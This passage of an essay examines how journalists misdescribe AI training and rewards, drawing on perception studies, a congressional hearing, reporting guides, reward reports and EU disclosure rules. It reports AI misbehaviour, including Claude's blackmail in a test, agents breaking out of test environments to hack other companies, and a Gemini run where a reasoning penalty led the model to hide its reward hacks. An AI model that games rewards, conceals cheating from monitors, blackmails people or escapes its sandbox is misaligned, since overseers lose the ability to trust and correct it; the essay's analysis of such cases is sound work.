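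People may also judge the parts of an AI system differently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that split an AI into a language model and a component that acts. Participants judged the acting component to be more of a cause. A reporter who calls ROME an "agent" instead of a language model might therefore make it seem more responsible for the mining, though the study didn't test news stories.

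*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) argues that humanlike features should lower perceived risk, because they raise trust and people who trust a system more see less risk in it. If so, a headline about a machine that thinks for itself could make people too relaxed rather than more afraid.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because the link between trust and perceived risk is a correlation, and correlations can't simply be chained together. If humanlikeness and trust had a correlation of 0.5, and trust and perceived risk one of −0.5, the correlation between humanlikeness and perceived risk could lie anywhere in the range

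−0.25 ± 0.75

or from −1 to 0.5. A machine that seems to have intentions might win people's trust in its abilities and still frighten them. Most of the research behind the first link also concerns names, faces and conversational style, and not news reports. In Chen's first study, people who saw the companion video trusted a chatbot's answers less than people who saw the tool video, by 4.31 to 4.77 on the seven-point scale.

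### What "only predicts words" might do

The next-word description could also lead people to underestimate what AI systems can do. Someone who hears that a chatbot only predicts words may conclude that it can't pursue a goal, and so may dismiss a report that an AI broke into a company's computers. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the commands used to break into a server are also strings of tokens, and rewards can make a model more likely to write them.

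There is little evidence that the phrase has this effect. The closest test is Chen and colleagues' machine video, which explained how a language model generates text. People who watched it did not rate language models' mental capacities, such as having intentions, reliably lower than people who saw no video did. Viewers also felt more positive about language models (4.98 compared with 4.48). Chen and colleagues didn't ask about danger, so a false sense of safety remains possible.

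The machine video had a clear benefit in the second study, in which participants answered factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Those who had seen the video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves, such as one saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

This supports Mishra's view that people who picture a database will trust chatbots too much. For the 45 per cent who gave that answer, "it guesses the next word" would be a large improvement, even though it leaves out most of post-training.

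### What reached Congress

Senator Murphy's tweet about ChatGPT's chemistry shows that a false account of training can reach a legislator, but not that it changed a law or a vote. A June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party shows more fully how lawmakers use such cases. The committee had invited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy.

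Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, brought up the blackmail test. He emphasised that it was an experiment, then said he was troubled by "the idea that my computer could turn on me" and use his banking data (U.S. Congress, 2025). Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it, and moved on to the risks of Chinese models, but Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

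Clark's written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), gave a better answer. He explains that the company in the test was fictional, that the situation was extreme, and that Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in the real world. He also says that "models from every major AI lab exhibit similar behaviors when tested". That is too broad if it refers to blackmail, since Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone in the main version of the test. He then recommends that the government pay for more testing of AI models, including for "risks like the blackmail example".

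A test from one of the eight cases supported a specific request to Congress, but the press played little visible part. Dunn said he had read about the test in Clark's own newsletter, and he knew it was an experiment. He was wrong about how far the result applied to his own computer, or at least too quick to fear that it did, and the developer sitting in front of him didn't address that.

In the remark Willison quotes, an Anthropic alignment researcher told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the company had meant the test to reach policymakers. The researcher wanted results "visceral enough to land with people", which would make the risk feel real to anyone who had never thought about it.

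This is one unnamed person's account of the purpose, and a test designed to persuade can still be sound. But someone looking for a vivid result will choose a different scenario from someone trying to estimate how often a model misbehaves. A politician who hears about the affair and the threat, but not how researchers kept revising the prompts, could think the test was meant to estimate that rate, even if reporters made no errors.

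It is also hard to tell how much the blackmail test influenced the committee. Representative Johnson said the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", but by then they had also heard about superintelligence, a possible global crisis and sleeper agents hidden in Chinese models.

The best-documented reactions in Congress followed real events. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked into other companies. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill introduced that month that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 29 House Democrats wrote to the two companies in August for an explanation and called for hearings.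 Years of stories about runaway machines may have made lawmakers quicker to respond, but the bill and the letters don't show whether they did.

### An official database with the wrong reasons

Errors can also reach governments through databases built from news. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents, and its entry on ROME includes an AI-generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident. That explanation discusses a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, agents that deleted emails, coding tools that caused outages at Amazon's cloud service, and talking toys, but not ROME. It concludes that "these examples" caused real harm and therefore qualify.

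ROME may well belong in the database, since the mining raised its developers' costs. But the entry gives no valid reason for including it, and its summary presents the case as a sign of "harmful emergent behaviors in autonomous AI systems", although the cause is unknown. An official counting incidents would add ROME to the total without seeing either problem.

The OECD warns on the same page that nobody should report the monitor's contents as the official view of the OECD or its members. It is unclear whether any policymaker has relied on the entry, so it shows only how an error could influence policy.

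### Can a wrong story be a useful warning?

Full Fact reports that Colonel Hamilton called the drone's attack plausible even after admitting that it hadn't happened. On this view, a vivid story that gets the details wrong can still draw attention to a real danger.

The blogger Zvi makes a similar point about the hearing with Clark in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened the hearing with a clip of an army of villains that he attributed to *The Matrix*, and warned of a "rogue AI army". Zvi found this excruciating, but conceded that such half-right associations can lead politicians to "realize some rather obvious true things". Krishnamoorthi then argued that nobody should release advanced AI until they know it is safe.

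The events of July 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and because this could have raised their score, it was roughly the kind of behaviour Hamilton had warned about. Someone who took the drone story seriously in 2023 would have been less surprised by it.

A story can describe a real danger but give the wrong cause, which matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Readers who believe that science fiction taught Claude to blackmail people will worry about novels instead of gaps in safety training. Those who believe that ROME wanted money may not ask why its test environment let it reach an outside computer.

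A warning about AI may not need vivid falsehoods to be persuasive. The warning articles in Hou's experiment changed people's views of AI's effect on society by arguing directly that it was dangerous, though the articles were hardly restrained and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

A more serious objection is that corrections discredit true warnings. Someone who remembers that Facebook's bots had no secret plan and that the killer drone never existed may assume that the next alarming report is false too. This is plausible, though the response to the July disclosures counts slightly against it, since a bill appeared within the month despite the earlier retractions. But lawmakers may react differently from the public, and the companies themselves had confirmed the break-ins. Jack Shanahan had almost the opposite worry about the drone story, that its retraction had made no difference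 to people who already distrusted the military.

Both reactions could be common among different people. An experiment could measure them by showing one group a false story, its correction and then an accurate report of a real incident, while another group sees only the accurate report. If the first group believed the accurate report less, the corrections would have done the damage critics fear. No one appears to have published such an experiment using news about AI.

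## Reporting and disclosure practices that would reduce the errors

It is better to prevent errors about an AI's training than to correct them, because a correction may fail to undo a false story or may make people doubt the next true one. Reporters have several guides to covering AI, but these mostly cover hype, data and humanlike language, and contain little about rewards. Reporters also depend on developers to publish what they rewarded in training, which developers do unevenly.

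### What the guides for reporters cover

The best-known guide, *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), is by two Princeton computer scientists and lists mistakes they found in more than 50 stories. Their accompanying post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, names the five outlets they read, including The New York Times, CNN and VentureBeat.

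One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples closely resembles the coverage of OpenAI's robot hand. The New York Times had reported that a homework-marking program called Bakpax "teaches itself how to score", but the program compared students' answers with correct answers that people had given it. Kapoor and Narayanan classify this as a false claim about what a tool can do, though it is also a false claim about training. Two other pitfalls, downplaying human labour and implying that AI learns as people do, also concern training.

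None of the eighteen pitfalls mentions a reward or an objective. The one about misreporting studies would cover the claim that researchers had "confirmed" ROME's motive, because the paper contained no such confirmation. But it wouldn't cover an error that began in the research paper, such as DeepMind's "without Human Knowledge". The pitfall about repeating a company's publicity covers those cases. A reporter who remembers it will hesitate before copying OpenAI's "solve the Rubik's Cube", but won't know what to ask about the training.

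Two of the pitfalls could encourage mistakes in the other direction. Kapoor and Narayanan object to describing AI systems as acting independently of human supervision. That was sensible advice about homework software in 2022, but applying it strictly today would discourage reporters from accurately saying that an agent had opened a connection to an outside computer without being asked. They also object to grand phrases such as "the elemental act of next-word prediction" for making a mundane task sound remarkable. A reporter who agrees might then wrongly write that chatbots only predict the next word.

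The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, advises journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems. Following this advice would have removed "decided" from stories about Colonel Hamilton's drone, but not the false statement that the Air Force had trained one. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, changing only the humanlike wording made little difference to what readers believed.

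*How to report better on artificial intelligence*, which Kapoor wrote for the Columbia Journalism Review with the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen, offers more help with reporting on training. It explains how a model learns from labelled examples, and advises reporters to find out how much data the model trained on, what kind, and who labelled it. A 60 Minutes producer who followed this advice would have looked for Bengali in PaLM's data. The article also advises reporters to be wary when a company trains a model for one objective and uses it for another.

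But they don't mention reinforcement learning, although OpenAI had used it to train ChatGPT, one of their examples. Their advice about scores covers test results for a finished model, such as a claim of 95 per cent accuracy. A reporter could ask every question they suggest and still not learn what the model was rewarded for during training.

UNESCO's *Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a handbook for journalism teachers, reprints the eighteen pitfalls. In a foreword, Guy Berger, a former UNESCO official, suggests asking about the ethics of data collection, the labour of labelling, and how a developer records harm. He writes that "the most interesting thing about AI is often not the technicalities". That may be good advice for a story about police use of face recognition, but the accuracy of a story about what a system taught itself depends on the technicalities.

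The missing information would come from answering three of the questions already asked here about Absolute Zero Reasoner: what did the model learn from, what earned it a score, and who set the score?

### Three headlines, rewritten

The answers can fit in a headline.

| Published headline | Rewritten headline |
|---|---|
| New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans (Axios) | New AlphaGo learns from its own games, using DeepMind's win-or-lose score |
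| A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube … (MIT Technology Review, first part) | Robot hand practised Rubik's Cube turns in simulation, with OpenAI rewarding each completed move |
| Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts (Euronews) | Anthropic traces Claude's test blackmail to web text and gaps in its safety rewards |

The three new headlines total 39 words, up from 35 in the full originals, and they are duller. The AlphaGo headline still omits the search procedure, which supplied half of what the network learned from, and the robot hand headline omits the ordinary program that chose the turns. If an editor had room for only one of the two facts about the hand, the program would be the better choice.

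The same approach works for descriptions that make a system sound too simple. Scripps News could have written that language models predict the next word and that their training also rewarded answers people liked.

### Reward reports

A reporter can name the reward only if the developer has described it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document for such descriptions. A reward report records what designers want a system to optimise, why they chose that, and what happened after release. The developer updates it whenever the system changes.

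According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), a reward report has six sections. "Optimization Intent" covers the measures of performance and how the system might fail. "Institutional Interface" covers the outside groups the system deals with and how it will remain accountable to them. The sections on implementation and evaluation include how the developer turns users' feedback into a measure of performance.

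Many developers already publish model cards, short documents about a model's data, uses and test results. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of these would not be enough, because a model card doesn't record why the designers picked a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would change their minds. Users who always reach a model through the same website may also not notice when it is replaced.

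A public reward report on ChatGPT could have helped reporters explain why an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users. Gilbert and colleagues had already listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the things that can act as a chatbot's reward. The report would have recorded that OpenAI started rewarding the model for such ratings in April 2025, and flattery would have been an obvious risk to list with that change. Reporters could have read this as soon as users complained, instead of waiting a week for OpenAI's second explanation.

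Gilbert and colleagues' main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and they planned to document other popular systems with contributions from the public. Outsiders can document a system this way only if its developer has published its methods, because otherwise they don't know what reward was used.

The reward report framework treats every kind of training as a form of reinforcement learning, so a language model's pretraining loss counts as a source of reward. This is mathematically reasonable, but it blurs the distinction reporters most need to get right, between imitating text and earning a score. A reward report for the public should list each stage of training separately.

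### What companies publish now

Google's 2025 *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes the kinds of data used in the model's post-training, including human preferences and solutions to mathematics problems. It also mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that can use theorem-proving and other multi-step problems, but it does not specify what earned a reward.

Some models came with even less documentation. Fortune reported criticism of the short model cards for another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for Meta's Llama 4. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

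The documents were much longer by 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, but its section on model training starts on page 8 and ends by page 9. Google gives far more space to the risk of losing control of a model, including an assessment of "specification gaming", in which a model meets the literal terms of a task but not its purpose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 likewise reported strange language that appeared during a few reinforcement learning tasks.

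These documents say more about how models respond to rewards than about the rewards themselves. That helps readers judge safety, but a journalist who wants to know what a model learned to do, and how it was scored, may not find out until something goes wrong. For example, OpenAI described its "Nerdy" reward only after users had noticed goblins in its models' output.

### A penalty on the wrong text

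Google made an unusually informative disclosure in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for the shortcuts known as reward hacking. The penalty also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Developers read that reasoning to find out whether a model is cheating. If a penalty depends partly on what the model writes there, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Training reinforces whichever works, and Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

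Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full safety report. Over the run, features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61 per cent less common. The model failed to mention 11.2 per cent of its hacks at the start and 36.4 per cent by the end.

It would be easy to report this as a 61 per cent fall in the shortcuts that the model openly discussed, but the 61 per cent refers to words. Suppose that the number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, in line with the features of the solutions. For every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end, and the two kinds would change as follows:

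unmentioned: 11.2 → 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

mentioned: 88.8 → 126 × 0.636 ≈ 80

On that assumption, the hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10 per cent, while the ones it kept quiet about quadrupled.

Google also reported a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes the explanation credible because it separates the effect of the misplaced penalty from the effects of training in general. ROME's developers published no such comparison. Google's is still only one comparison, on what it calls a "small training run, not part of any production model".

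Cheng, who posted the passage on LessWrong, kept that qualification and quoted the numbers accurately. But he put the passage directly after a remark that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually able to control what it writes in its reasoning. A hurried reader might conclude that the accident happened to Gemini 3.1 Pro and explains this ability, which the passage doesn't support. A headline such as "Google teaches its AI to hide cheating" would be worse, because it would present an accident in a small experiment as a policy for a product.

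Companies that disclose such accidents also expose themselves to criticism. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concerns similar mistakes at Anthropic ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). Redwood argues that these mistakes could give a misleading picture of how current models behave, though it doesn't regard them as representative of Anthropic's safety work. The criticism is useful, but a company that kept its accidents secret would have avoided it.

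### What European law requires

A legal duty to document training also applies to companies that would rather not disclose it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the main design choices, the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It must also describe the training data, where it came from and how the developer selected it.

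The document required by Annex XI of the EU AI Act is close to what a reporter needs, but reporters have no right to see it. Developers are only required to give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request, and officials must protect trade secrets. Businesses that build products on the model receive a shorter set of information, listed in Annex XII, that covers the training data but not the training objective. The public gets a summary of the content used for training. Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the Annex XI document unless the law classes their model as a systemic risk.

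Annex XI could help officials check a news story before acting on it, but journalists can't use it to check the story before publishing. Lawmakers could change this with little extra disclosure by requiring a public paragraph that names the data, the kind of reward and the source of the scores at each stage of training.

The phrase "designed to optimise for" also limits disclosure to what developers intended. If officials had asked OpenAI about its Nerdy reward in 2025, an honest answer would have been that it encouraged a playful, nerdy style, because nobody at the company knew yet that it also favoured goblins. Such unintended effects are a good reason for developers to keep adding to the record after release, as Gilbert and colleagues propose.

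### Whether better sources produce better news

Nobody appears to have tested whether a checklist or a reward report improves AI journalism. The best evidence on sources comes from health news. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial with nine press offices at journals, universities and similar bodies.

The trial involved 312 press releases. For 64, the researchers suggested changing the headline and main claims to match the strength of the evidence, so that a release about a correlation would not claim a cause. For another 79, they suggested stating explicitly whether the study could show cause and effect. They suggested both changes for 80 and neither for the remaining 89.

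Adams and colleagues compared the resulting news in two ways. When they grouped the press releases by random assignment, 56 per cent of news headlines matched the evidence if the researchers had suggested matching claims, and 52 per cent did if they hadn't. When they grouped the releases by whether their claims matched the evidence, the figures were 60 and 32 per cent.

The two results differ so much because press officers didn't always accept the suggestions and many releases in the other groups were already cautious, so the groups ended up much alike. The second comparison avoids this problem but loses the benefit of randomisation, because a careful press officer may work with careful scientists on subjects that reporters find easier to get right. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their most striking result is a correlation.

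The press offices did not seem to lose any coverage by being cautious. In the randomised comparison, 55 per cent of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested matching claims.

Publicity about the problem may also help. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, compared press releases from before and after Sumner and colleagues published their study of exaggeration. The share of relevant releases that overstated causation fell from 28 to 13 per cent. But the samples were small, other changes in the same period could explain the drop, and news coverage did not clearly improve.

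Some of this probably carries over to AI, because reporters in both fields rely on what the source gives them. The AI researcher Abeba Birhane told CJR that reporters "tend to just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said". For example, some journalists who relied on Anthropic's short post about Claude's blackmail missed the gap in safety training.

The effect is likely to be weaker in AI for three reasons. Health researchers can apply the clear rule that correlation alone doesn't establish cause, but no such rule determines when "taught itself" is acceptable. The press officers in the trial also worked for institutions that had agreed to take part, whereas an AI company announcing a product has a commercial reason to make it sound remarkable. Finally, stories about AI often start from a screenshot or a conference talk, as the ROME and drone stories did, and press officers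 can't improve those.

### Secrecy, deadlines and readers' patience

Developers can describe a reward without publishing the details that companies may object to sharing. The exact formulas and weights may well be trade secrets, and publishing the criteria for a safety reward could help people get around it. OpenAI disclosed that it had rewarded GPT-4o for user ratings without revealing how much they counted, and that was enough to explain the problem to the public. DeepSeek and ROME's developers disclosed much more, describing exactly what their models had to do to earn a reward for programming.

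Editors who worry that readers won't sit through an explanation of training can keep it very short. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter explained the robot hand's training in two sentences. The trial by Adams and colleagues also offers some reassurance, though it measured whether newsrooms picked up a release, not whether people finished the article.

The Facebook and ROME papers had been public for weeks before most of the coverage, so reporters had time to read them. VentureBeat found the robot hand's planning program on the day of the announcement. Deadlines are an obstacle when a story breaks in an afternoon and there is no technical paper to check, as happened with the drone story.

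When a developer doesn't answer, as Alibaba didn't when The Block asked about ROME, the reporter can write "The researchers did not say why" instead of inventing a motive.

### When the developer doesn't know the cause

The hardest objection is that developers often can't tell which reward produced a behaviour. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier proposal for such documents, concedes that designers lack ways to predict what effects a reward will have in a particular setting. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's flattery was tentative.

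In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a method for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. The paper, which has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, says that qualitative arguments "currently dominate" discussion of the subject. If the method works on the largest models, a developer could publish the measured cause of a trait instead of a plausible explanation.

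A developer should describe the reward it used even if it doesn't know whether that reward caused the model's behavior. OpenAI knew that it had added user ratings to GPT-4o's training, whether or not they made the model flatter people. A reporter can state the added reward as a fact and attribute the explanation to the company, as in "OpenAI began rewarding answers that users rated highly, and believes this contributed to the flattery".
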